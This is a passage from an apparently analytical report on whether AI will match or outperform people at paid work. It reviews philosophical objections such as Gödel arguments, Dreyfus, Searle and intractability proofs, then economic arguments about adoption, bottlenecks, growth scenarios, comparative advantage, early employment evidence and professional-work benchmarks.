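The second premise depends on what computers can imitate. Turing (1950) showed that a digital computer with enough storage and speed can mimic any machine that jumps between a finite number of distinct states. The brain is not such a machine, because a tiny difference in a nerve impulse can have a large effect. Turing replied that a computer doesn't have to predict exactly what a continuous machine will do, as long as it gives the right sort of answer. For example, an analogue calculator might give a slightly different value of pi each time. A digital computer could pass for it by choosing random values from 3.12 to 3.16, with the middle values more likely. Similarly, a firm that replaces its bookkeeper with a computer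 needs correct accounts, whether or not they match exactly what the bookkeeper would have written.

Chalmers also argues that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. A sceptic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

Neither argument shows what human-level AI would cost, when it would arrive or how it would work. An emulated brain might cost far more to run than a person's wage. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100, but would have been surprised to see it by 2040. The brain's existence is also no evidence that language models will succeed. Matching people is also different from outperforming them. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, a more accurate emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one, so an emulated accountant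 would outperform the original only by being faster or cheaper.

### Gödel's theorem

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel shows that the mind is not a machine. The theorem is about formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. Gödel proved that any consistent system capable of a modest amount of arithmetic has a true statement that it can't prove. This "Gödel sentence" amounts to "the system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the statement would be false. A consistent system therefore can't prove it, which makes it true.

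The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out how Lucas used this result:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works like a formal system, because it has fixed starting assumptions and fixed operations.
2. There is therefore a Gödel sentence that the machine can't produce.
3. A person can see that this sentence is true.
4. The person is therefore not that machine, and the same reasoning applies to any other machine.

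Adding the missing sentence to the machine doesn't help, because the enlarged machine has a new Gödel sentence of its own.

The third step is the weak one. A person can tell that the sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Lucas replied that human inconsistencies are mistakes, which people correct when they notice them. But people may have inconsistencies that they never notice. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also argued that people could be machines without knowing their own program. The system that describes a human mind might be so complicated that nobody could ever work out its Gödel sentence.

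C. H. Whiteley gave the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas can't assert it without contradicting himself, though everyone else can see that it is true. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that Lucas's mind was weaker than other people's.

The physicist Roger Penrose published a new version of the argument from Gödel's theorem in 1994. Suppose a formal system captures all of a person's reasoning. Penrose argued that the person knows this reasoning is sound and can therefore see that the system's Gödel sentence is true, which the system can't prove. This version still assumes that people can know their reasoning is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott pointed out that Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for 11 years before anyone refuted it. Penrose answered that mathematicians can correct such mistakes and that only their "unassailable"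 conclusions count, but McDermott found this too vague. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable.

Even if the Gödelian argument were sound, it would matter little for paid work. Lucas claimed only that the mind is better than any given machine in one respect, the ability to assert that machine's Gödel sentence, and people aren't paid to do that. Penrose thought that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but Chalmers points out that engineers might then build a machine that uses the same processes. Lucas's argument never ruled out machines proving ordinary theorems, so the AI proofs of 2026 don't refute it, but it also gives no reason to think that machines can't compete with mathematicians.

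### Skill that nobody can write down as rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1972 that much human skill doesn't consist of following rules. An experienced driver doesn't consult a list of instructions, and any such list would need further rules about when to apply the first ones. Turing had already considered a similar argument, in which a driver has a rule for a red light and a rule for a green one, but none for both coming on together. He agreed that no rulebook could cover every case. But he distinguished the rules people consciously follow from the laws of nature that govern their bodies, and argued that people could lack a complete rulebook and still be machines.

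Failing to find such laws would prove little. Turing had written a short program that answered any sixteen-digit number with another, and he challenged anyone to predict its replies to new numbers from its earlier replies. The program followed exact laws, but an observer would have had almost no chance of discovering them.

Dreyfus was writing about programs in which engineers spelled out knowledge as symbols and rules. According to Chalmers, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a neural network. Language models are neural networks, and they learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the time, but his argument doesn't rule out machines that acquire skills by training, though it can be hard to ensure that the training contains those skills.

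### The limits of mathematical models

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that people are entirely physical but argue that human-level AI is impossible. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms carry out mathematical models. A human being is what they call a complex system, one that keeps evolving, is never in equilibrium and behaves differently in different contexts. They argue that mathematics can only partly model such systems, so no program can reproduce all of their behavior.

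The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the median player has 52 cents, while the expected average is about $13,150 because a few players have become enormously rich.

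Machine learning also relies on averages. A developer trains a model to make few errors on past data, and statistical theory guarantees similar accuracy on new data only if they come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition is never met for human behaviour and its surroundings, because they are not ergodic.

But the absence of a guarantee doesn't prove that a model will fail. Employers have no such guarantee for their human staff, who also learn from the past and then face new situations. Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain can respond well to such situations without any preparation. If so, at least one physical system can do it, and they need to explain why no artificial one could. They argue that its builders would need a model of the whole system, but evolution produced the brain without one. A non-ergodic process can also be modelled, since a few lines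 of code can simulate the gamble. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is far simpler than a real complex system. Their case therefore depends on real systems having too few recurring patterns for a machine to learn, which the mathematics of ergodicity doesn't establish.

They also object to the argument from the brain. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, which nobody can measure, and would reproduce only one possible course of its behaviour. This is a good objection to copying a particular person particle by particle, but it is weaker against Chalmers, who asks only for approximate patterns of behaviour. People keep their skills through a night's sleep, though it changes the state of a vast number of those particles, which suggests that the skills don't depend on the exact state. A simulation also doesn't need to produce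 more than one possible course of behaviour to match a human worker, who produces only one.

Landgrebe and Smith are more cautious about test results. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that a strong model had not solved consistently. The audit found material flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, along with signs that models had seen some solutions in training. Seeing solutions would have raised scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which would have lowered them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that bad tests can't prove AGI impossible, and that language models are very effective at software engineering when people review the output carefully.

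Some people who hold this view predict that machines will fail tests made from new, secret material because they can't handle anything absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's results on the private ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against this, as are AI proofs of long-open conjectures, though games and proofs both have fixed rules.

### The intractability theorem

A program that behaves like a person might exist and still take too long to find. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have proved that this is so. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions:

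- Ingenia can collect error-free examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.
- The method must find a program, small enough to fit in the available memory, whose responses are human-like slightly more often than chance.
- The method doesn't have to succeed every time.

In symbols, the program has to satisfy

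Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε

where A(s) is its response to situation s, B is the set of all possible responses, Bₛ is the set of human-like ones and ε is a small margin. If 10 of 1,000 possible responses are human-like, random guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and the program has to do only a little better.

According to the theorem, even this task is intractable, because the time any method needs grows faster than any fixed power of the situation's size. Suppose a situation takes 100 binary digits to describe. A method whose running time grew with the cube of that number would need a million steps, while one whose running time doubled with every digit would need about 10³⁰. The result relies on the standard assumption that a large class of difficult problems, called NP-hard, has no fast solution.

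The proof links Ingenia's task to another problem that computer scientists already consider intractable. In that problem, a computer receives examples with yes-or-no labels and must determine whether some small program predicts every label or no small program does noticeably better than chance. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the computer could run it on the labelled examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. A program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and repeated failure would point to the second. Because the problem has no fast solution, Ingenia's method can't exist.

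Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning. Ingenia needs a method that learns from examples of human behaviour. The proof assumes a method that also learns from the labelled examples in the other problem, which may have nothing to do with people. The proof therefore shows only that no fast method can learn from every possible source of examples, which computer scientists already knew. Cryptographers design functions that nobody can learn from examples, and Turing meant his sixteen-digit program to be just as hard to learn.

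Guerzhoy applies the proof to other tasks. If "human behaviour" is replaced with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the same steps would show that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, yet computers learned to do this in 2012. The same steps would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Human behaviour is also highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. A learning method that suits this structure may succeed where a blind search would fail. Children learn human behaviour from a limited number of examples, though evolution had a very long time to prepare them for it.

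Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-level AI is feasible. To repair the theorem, someone would have to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this behaviour in particular is hard to learn. They could argue that people can carry out algorithms, some of which may be impossible to learn from inputs and outputs alone. But people have little working memory and often write down the intermediate steps, and examples that included those steps might be much easier to learn from.

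Even a repaired theorem would apply to imitating people, not to doing their jobs. Van Rooij and colleagues call current AI systems "decoys" because the systems behave differently from people in an enormous number of situations. But an accounting program can behave differently from people and still produce better accounts, just as a calculator is useful partly because it doesn't make human mistakes. Van Rooij and colleagues also argue that the result covers broad abilities such as language and reasoning. Even if nobody could quickly assemble a mind from models of its parts, as they claim, employers often need only some of those parts.

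### Understanding and performance

In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of instructions for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the instructions the person passes out fluent answers without understanding them. Searle concluded that a computer running a program doesn't understand anything either, however good its answers are.

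Even if Searle was right, the answers in his thought experiment would still be good. A business could sell them, and a Chinese speaker who charged more for the same answers would lose customers. Chalmers sets Searle's objection aside and measures intelligence by what a system does, because systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that nobody can directly observe another person's thoughts either. An examiner checks whether a student understands a poem by asking questions, such as whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". A machine that could answer such questions as well as a good student would pass the same examination.

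Understanding still matters to an employer if its absence causes mistakes. The claim that a model will fail in unfamiliar cases because it doesn't understand its work is a prediction about performance, which tests can check. Consciousness matters apart from performance only in services where it is part of what the customer wants. A grieving person may want to talk to someone who has also lost a parent, and a machine can't offer that, however good its replies are.

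### Whether "AGI" refers to anything

Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, object to the question itself because they argue that "AGI" doesn't refer to any particular technology, and that people mostly define it in ways that suit their finances or a fringe ideology. They cite the profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly use to define AGI, and Mark Zuckerberg's admission that he has no short definition.

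They think the term is harmful as well as vague. It encourages people to believe that a program good at predicting words can also do science by itself, fill gaps in social services or solve climate change. It also helps companies attract public money and avoid regulation. One of their examples is that the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. They suggest asking people who talk about the promise or threat of AGI which social problems they want to cover up.

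All of this could be true even if machines took over a great deal of paid work. Someone could predict, for example, that by 2035 software will prepare company accounts more accurately and cheaply than accountants. That prediction doesn't use the term "AGI", and whether it is true doesn't depend on who would profit. ESPAI's questions about tasks and occupations don't depend on the term either.

Hanna and Bender are right that skill at one task is not enough to show skill at another. Even someone who replaces "AGI" with a list of tasks still needs evidence for each task, or a good reason to expect success at one to carry over to the next. Some promises made for AGI can't go on such a list. Ending homelessness, for example, depends on housing, budgets and political choices as well as on how well a worker performs.

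### Whether human intelligence is general

Some critics argue that even people don't have general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists explain this by a general ability they call *g*. Others think *g* is a product of the statistics, or that people have many separate abilities, none of which deserves to be called intelligence. Chalmers adds that even if *g* is real, abilities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines.

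van Rooij and colleagues take the opposite view and see generality as a key property of human intelligence. A person can play chess, work out why an opponent has left the room angrily, and later use the incident in a novel. A defender of separate abilities could reply that this takes several skills, and that people differ greatly in each of them.

Chalmers shows that the argument for rapidly improving AI doesn't have to assume that intelligence is a single thing. It requires one ability that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, as programming might, and a second ability that improves along with it. Whether the second improves is a separate question for each ability, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

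The claim that AI will outperform people at all paid work assumes even less. If human intelligence is a collection of separate skills, machines only have to match the skills employers pay for, and no single machine needs all of them. But denying general intelligence weakens one common reason for expecting this to happen soon. AI's success at mathematics is good evidence that it will learn to manage if a single ability lies behind both, but weak evidence if the two are separate.

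## The view that much work will stay with people even if AI is capable

A machine with every human ability still might not do all the work. Many economists and some computer scientists expect AI to become very capable but people to keep doing much of the paid work. Some of their arguments imply only that machines will take a few decades longer to take over the work, while others would apply even if machines were better at everything.

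### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy, but slowly, because inventing a technology is only the start of putting it to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a presentation for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages.

| Stage | Example from software | Why it takes time |
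| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Language models that can write code | Research is slow, and some of it needs data from real use |
| Products | Coding agents | Someone has to turn a model's abilities into a tool that fits the work |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to direct agents | Users find out what works by trial and error |
| Adaptation | Companies might write their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, jobs and laws have to change |

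When mistakes are dangerous, testing slows the early stages of development. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to try each version on real roads before they could safely collect the data for a better one. According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, the argument implies that each round of AI progress must wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

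Adaptation is the slowest stage. In a steam-powered factory, one huge engine drove all the machines through belts and gears. Owners first tried replacing the engine with electric power and changing nothing else, which didn't work. The large gains came once they used electricity's portability to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line. That took about 40 years and also changed how firms trained, hired and dismissed workers.

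Narayanan applied this reasoning to the latest AI in a July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He separated four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that builds its own successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. He argued that none automatically leads to the others. For example, an AI company might automate its own research, but a new medical treatment would still need clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years. He concluded that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

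Narayanan even accepts one version of the claim that AGI is already here. He thinks current models could transform the economy without getting any better, once firms connect AI to their existing systems, professions supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and governments change rules that forbid useful applications.

Reliability is another obstacle. An agent that completes 70 per cent of its tasks may succeed at the same 70 per cent every time, so an employer can give it those tasks and keep the rest for people. Or it may have a 30 per cent chance of failing at any task, so someone has to check everything. Narayanan's team found that none of the agent benchmarks it examined distinguished between these cases. In the team's own tests of models released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

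The claim that human work will last is much harder to defend than the claim that no laboratory result will *suddenly* end it. Narayanan expects people to overcome most of the obstacles within a couple of decades. He and Kapoor acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Their position is also partly a recommendation. Narayanan thinks that AI owning and running companies would be catastrophic for human dignity and democracy even if it behaved well, so he wants policy to prevent it. A country could pass such a law, but that would not show that people run companies better than AI. Narayanan does expect people equipped with AI to outperform AI working alone. That will be true only while the person's contribution is worth more than the delay and mistakes they add.

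### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a mid-2025 reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that this history is a poor guide because the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a program that predicts sepsis, but in the meantime its doctors can start asking a chatbot about their patients without anyone's permission. Because AI communicates much as a person does, a lawyer can consult it like a junior colleague without redesigning the office first.

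More capable AI could also help firms adopt it by writing the software that connects it to their records, training staff and preparing applications to regulators. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to help cut red tape too. AI companies face few of these obstacles because they have skilled users and little regulation. Slow adoption elsewhere would therefore not prevent them from automating AI research.

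The two sides even disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, and notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people can try a free chatbot without changing how they work. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while AI as Normal Technology cites a 2024 survey in which about 12 per cent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Both figures are old, and the gap between them shows how much estimates of adoption depend on what counts as use.

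AI will probably speed up some steps of adoption far more than others. It can produce documents and software quickly, but it can't complete a five-year study of patients in one year. Competition could also speed up adoption, because a new company can organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from firms that are slow to change. Adoption could therefore be much faster in software or advertising than in hospitals and courts, where the law limits who may compete.

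### Bottlenecks

Even instant adoption would have a limited effect if AI could do only part of each job. Suppose a lawyer's case takes 40 hours. If AI makes 36 of those hours' work instantaneous and the other four stay as they are, the lawyer can finish ten cases in the time that one used to take. If AI eliminates only 20 hours, the lawyer can finish two. In general, if AI makes a share *s* of working time instantaneous, output per worker can rise to at most

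1 / (1 − s)

times its old level. The limit is twofold when *s* is 50 per cent, tenfold at 90 per cent and a hundredfold at 99 per cent. If AI does the 36 hours' work ten times faster instead of instantly, the case still takes 7.6 hours, and output rises only 5.3 times.

Narayanan's account of software engineering fits this formula. He divides the work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that someone can take responsibility for. AI mainly speeds up the middle part, which he says was perhaps a third of the work. If AI made that part instant, output would rise by at most half. He thinks the other two parts are growing, which would reduce the gain further.

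The formula describes output per worker, so it doesn't directly predict how many people will have jobs. If lawyers become ten times as productive and clients bring ten times as many cases, law firms need as many lawyers as before. If clients bring only twice as many cases, firms need a fifth as many lawyers. Narayanan expects demand to grow a lot. AI makes it easier to file lawsuits, for example, which creates work for lawyers. He also sees no limit to how much text people might want translated.

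However, demand doesn't always keep up, and a technology can increase employment in an occupation for years and then reduce it. Narayanan mentions that cash machines led banks to open more branches, which increased the number of human tellers. That was true in the early decades, but US teller employment later fell as customers began banking online and by phone.

Bottlenecks also protect workers only while the remaining tasks stay hard for machines. The formula does not rule out AI eventually doing the lawyer's last four hours of work.

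### Weak links and economic growth

The economist Charles Jones applies similar reasoning to the whole economy. He calls bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In 1986, for example, the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, however well its other parts worked. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. Despite these gains in computing power, the US economy kept growing at about 2 per cent a year.

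Software accounts for about 2 per cent of US output. If its supply became unlimited and everything else stayed the same, the formula above gives a gain of only about 2 per cent. The weak point is the assumption that everything else stays the same. Unlimited software of today's kinds might add little, but software that could run a laboratory or a robot would change the other tasks too.

Jones and Christopher Tonetti attribute about half of past economic growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026). In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), they estimate that within a given task, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. With a three-point gap, a machine's productivity relative to a person's doubles about every 23 years, so much of the benefit of automating a task comes later, as the machine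 keeps improving.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, notes that the resulting forecasts are modest, with output about 4 per cent higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth that might become detectable some time after 2100. Many AI researchers find this absurd because they expect AI to take over the weak links too. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees that growth would speed up if that happened, but says the speed-up would require automating the vast majority of the weak links.

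Both sides could accept the formula and disagree only about how soon *s* will approach 100 per cent. Most of the gain comes at the end. Automating the first 90 per cent of working time raises output up to tenfold, and automating the next 9 per cent raises it up to tenfold again. One would therefore expect slow growth for a long time even if full automation were on its way, so slow growth is weak evidence that full automation is far off. This may partly explain why experts disagree more about the economic effects of highly capable AI than about how fast AI will improve, as Karger and colleagues found.

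The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity is now mainly of historical interest. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. He concluded that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The method is reasonable, but Acemoglu took his savings from early studies of chatbots and similar tools, and AI agents can now do far more than those tools could.

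### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed version of the same method to compare three possible paths for the US economy, without assigning probabilities to them. The Anthropic Institute published the paper in September, and Anton Korinek leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI.

The model divides workers into two groups. Management, professional, sales and office occupations, which employ 62 per cent of US workers, involve cognitive work that AI can affect. All other occupations, such as construction, involve work that AI does not affect. When AI displaces cognitive workers, many have to look for jobs in the other group, which takes time because a software engineer, for example, can't quickly become an electrician.

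| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Share of all tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those tasks for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each task done with AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for every 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
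| **Results in 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive workers' wages compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

A short calculation comes close to the model's results for total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

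productivity gain ≈ share of tasks done with AI × gain per task × labour's share of income

The paper measures the gain per task on a logarithmic scale, on which 35 per cent is 0.30 and 123 per cent is 0.80. In the modest scenario, people use AI for a fifth of the 20 per cent of tasks it could affect, or 4 per cent of all tasks. Multiplying 0.04 by 0.30 and by labour's initial share of 0.6 gives 0.7 per cent, the same result as the full model. In the extreme scenario, where the share of tasks is 0.30 and the gain per task is 0.80, the same calculation gives 14.4 per cent, compared with 13.4 per cent in the model. GDP rises by more than productivity because higher returns encourage investment.

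The scenarios are so far apart because the model multiplies together AI's reach, its use and its gain per task. Each of these is only 2.5 to 3 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one, but the resulting productivity gain is about 20 times as large. Two people with only moderately different views of AI could therefore make very different economic forecasts.

The assumptions about automation and new tasks mostly affect who benefits. In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would compensate cognitive workers. That is roughly the combined size of Social Security and Medicare, the main US programmes for retired people.

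Even in the extreme scenario, AI is involved in only about half of today's cognitive work. The scenario also assumes no rapid progress in robotics, which is why wages in construction and similar jobs rise by a third. Capable robots would remove much of that protection. In the model, AI plays only a small role in speeding up research, because research still depends on physical tasks. The researchers say this effect is probably a lower bound, since they leave out some ways research and automation could speed each other up.

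### Work that customers want a person to do

In some jobs, being human is part of the service. Computers have played chess better than the world champion since the 1990s, yet people still pay to watch human tournaments because they want to see what a person can do. They watch sprinters for the same reason, even though a car is faster.

In care work, whether people prefer a human depends on the task. A patient may not mind whether a nurse or a machine measures a dose, as long as it is correct, but may want a person there when a doctor has bad news. Some people would prefer a machine for tasks they find embarrassing, such as help with washing. These preferences may change as people grow up with capable machines.

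Representative roles are different because the person in them must belong to a particular group. A juror is supposed to be one of the defendant's fellow citizens, and voters choose a legislator to speak for them as one of them. A machine might reach wiser verdicts or write better laws without meeting either condition. Parliament could change the rules to admit machines, but it would then be creating a new institution.

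The law often requires a person to take responsibility, for example by signing a company's accounts or approving the design of a bridge. Someone whom a court can fine or imprison has a reason to be careful, and victims know whom to sue. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system ran by itself. The system fell behind on the rent and approved staff leave indiscriminately. The shop lost $62,000 in four months, and people bore the losses because the AI system had no money of its own to lose.

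Legal responsibility may protect fewer jobs than it seems to. A rule that an engineer must sign each design preserves a lot of work if checking a design takes ten hours. But if AI becomes so reliable that a ten-minute check is enough, one engineer can sign for sixty times as many designs. A company with enough insurance could also take on the liability if the law allowed it.

Whether such work refutes the claim that AI will outperform people at *all* economically valuable work depends on what "outperform" means. One test is whether customers would still be dissatisfied if they couldn't tell who had done the work. A company that receives perfect accounts has no complaint about the accounts themselves. But a reader who learns that a machine wrote what seemed to be a poet's description of losing a child may feel cheated, even though the words haven't changed.

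Machines can fairly be compared with people when the customer is buying a result. A preference for people is then only a reason employers may not use the machines. But some customers are buying a person's participation, which a machine can't supply at any level of ability. Counting that as a failure of AI would be odd, since no improvement could correct it, so ESPAI's survey questions leave out such work.

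The exclusion makes sense for a forecast of what machines will be able to do, but not for a forecast of employment. People earn money from live music and companionship, so this work is economically valuable in the ordinary sense. If even a small part of it lasts, people will still have some paid work. Anyone who says AI will do "all" work should specify whether they mean what machines will be able to do or what jobs people will have.

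The size of this sector matters more than its existence. If machines made goods very cheap, people might spend much more of their income on human teachers, performers and carers. But they would need incomes to do so, and a large market for this work is much easier to imagine if many people own a share of the machines than if only a few do.

### Why people could keep jobs that machines do better

People can also stay employed without any such preference. Comparative advantage, the principle behind Herbert Simon's forecast about the division of work, depends on who is *relatively* better at each task. Suppose a machine can write ten reports or teach four lessons in an hour, while a person can write one report or teach two lessons. The machine is better at both. A town has ten hours of machine time and ten hours of human time, and needs 20 lessons.

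| Who teaches the 20 lessons | Reports written by the machine | Reports written by people | Total reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The machine, in five hours | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| People, in ten hours | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The town gets 40 more reports if people teach, even though they are slower than the machine. In the time it takes to teach one lesson, the machine could write 2.5 reports, whereas a person could write only half a report. As long as machine time is scarce, it makes sense to save it for the work where the machine has the greatest advantage over people.

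The same example shows why employment doesn't guarantee a living wage. If machine time costs $60 an hour, the machine's lessons cost $15 each. A person can teach two lessons an hour, so a school that cares only about the result will pay at most $30 an hour. If machine time falls to $6, a person can earn at most $3 an hour by teaching. The person still has a comparative advantage in teaching, but may not be able to afford food and rent.

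Cheap machines would also help workers by making many products cheaper, but land might not get cheaper, and the owners of machines might outbid workers for it. A minimum wage above $3 would not solve the problem, because the school would then hire the machine. Training and supervising a worker also cost money, so some people might not find work at any positive wage.

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), Korinek and Megan Juelfs considered what should happen if machines drive wages down in this way. They argued that avoiding mass misery would require distributing income by means other than wages, such as widely shared ownership of capital or public benefits. People who enjoy work could still do it for its own sake.

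In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo, another economist, assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. In his model, computers eventually do everything that growth depends on, though people may keep some less essential work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, which depends on how much is needed and how valuable it is in other uses. Labour's share of national income falls towards zero, but workers could still earn a good income, because the economy would be enormous.

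Comparative advantage is a good answer to the claim that better machines must leave people with nothing to do. But the argument assumes that AI outperforms people, so it can't be used to dispute the claim that AI will.

### Employment so far

AI has not yet had a large effect on total employment. Korinek and colleagues describe its effects on the US labour market as relatively muted despite rapid growth in use, and they describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. Narayanan points out that the number of translators has stayed roughly stable, although machine translation was nearly as good as human translation almost a decade ago. He and his colleagues also examined companies that blamed AI for laying off software engineers, and found that each was under financial pressure.

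Young workers are the main exception. Huxiu reports that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations highly exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than expected. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) cites an earlier study of US payroll records, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025) by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues. The study found that employment had fallen among young workers in the most exposed occupations but not among their older colleagues.

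One plausible explanation is that employers give beginners well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check, which AI does best, while experienced workers make more of the decisions. If so, firms may later lack experienced staff because they trained too few beginners. But "lower than expected" depends on how researchers estimate what would have happened without AI. Software companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back as interest rates rose, which could also have hurt young programmers most. Comparing workers of different ages in the same firm only partly rules this out, because firms that need to save money often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

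According to Huxiu, a European Central Bank survey found that companies that used AI heavily were more likely to be adding staff. AI may help those companies grow, but companies that are already growing may be more willing to spend money on AI. Even if AI causes them to hire, their competitors may be losing customers and cutting jobs.

These findings count against the simplest version of rapid replacement, in which a job disappears as soon as AI can do most of its tasks, but they can't show which of the three scenarios the economy is in. Korinek and colleagues note that muted effects so far are consistent with both a modest change and the beginning of an extreme one, since almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. By 2030, cognitive employment would be 0.5 per cent below its mid-2026 level in the modest scenario and 21.5 per cent below in the extreme one.

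Korinek told Axios, in *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and productivity gains are growing. A recession or another shock could hide the early signs. Comparing wages in cognitive jobs with wages in other jobs might help, because an ordinary recession would probably not raise electricians' pay while lowering accountants'.

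Employment figures are an indirect measure of what AI can do. Korinek told NPR, in *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), that "if the AI can do amazing things but nobody uses it", it will have no economic impact. If accountants still have jobs in 2030, the reason could be that AI makes too many mistakes, that firms have been slow to change, or that cheaper accounting has created more demand for it. Only the first would show that people are still better at accounting, and the way to find out is to test AI on the work itself.

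## How AI performs on real professional work

Several organisations now give AI models work that people are paid to do and compare the results with what a professional produced or would have to produce. The scores seem to conflict. On one test, a model's work beat a professional's more than twice as often as it lost, but on another, the best model fell short on about five projects out of six. Much of the difference comes from the work each test includes and its standard for success.

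| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Grading | Top score and date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's time horizons | Software tasks | Seconds to hours | Mostly automatic | About 3 hours at 80% success, May 2026 |
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | Professionals compare AI and human work | 74% as good or better, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Finished freelance projects | 29 hours | People compare AI and human work | 15.8% as good or better, July 2026 |
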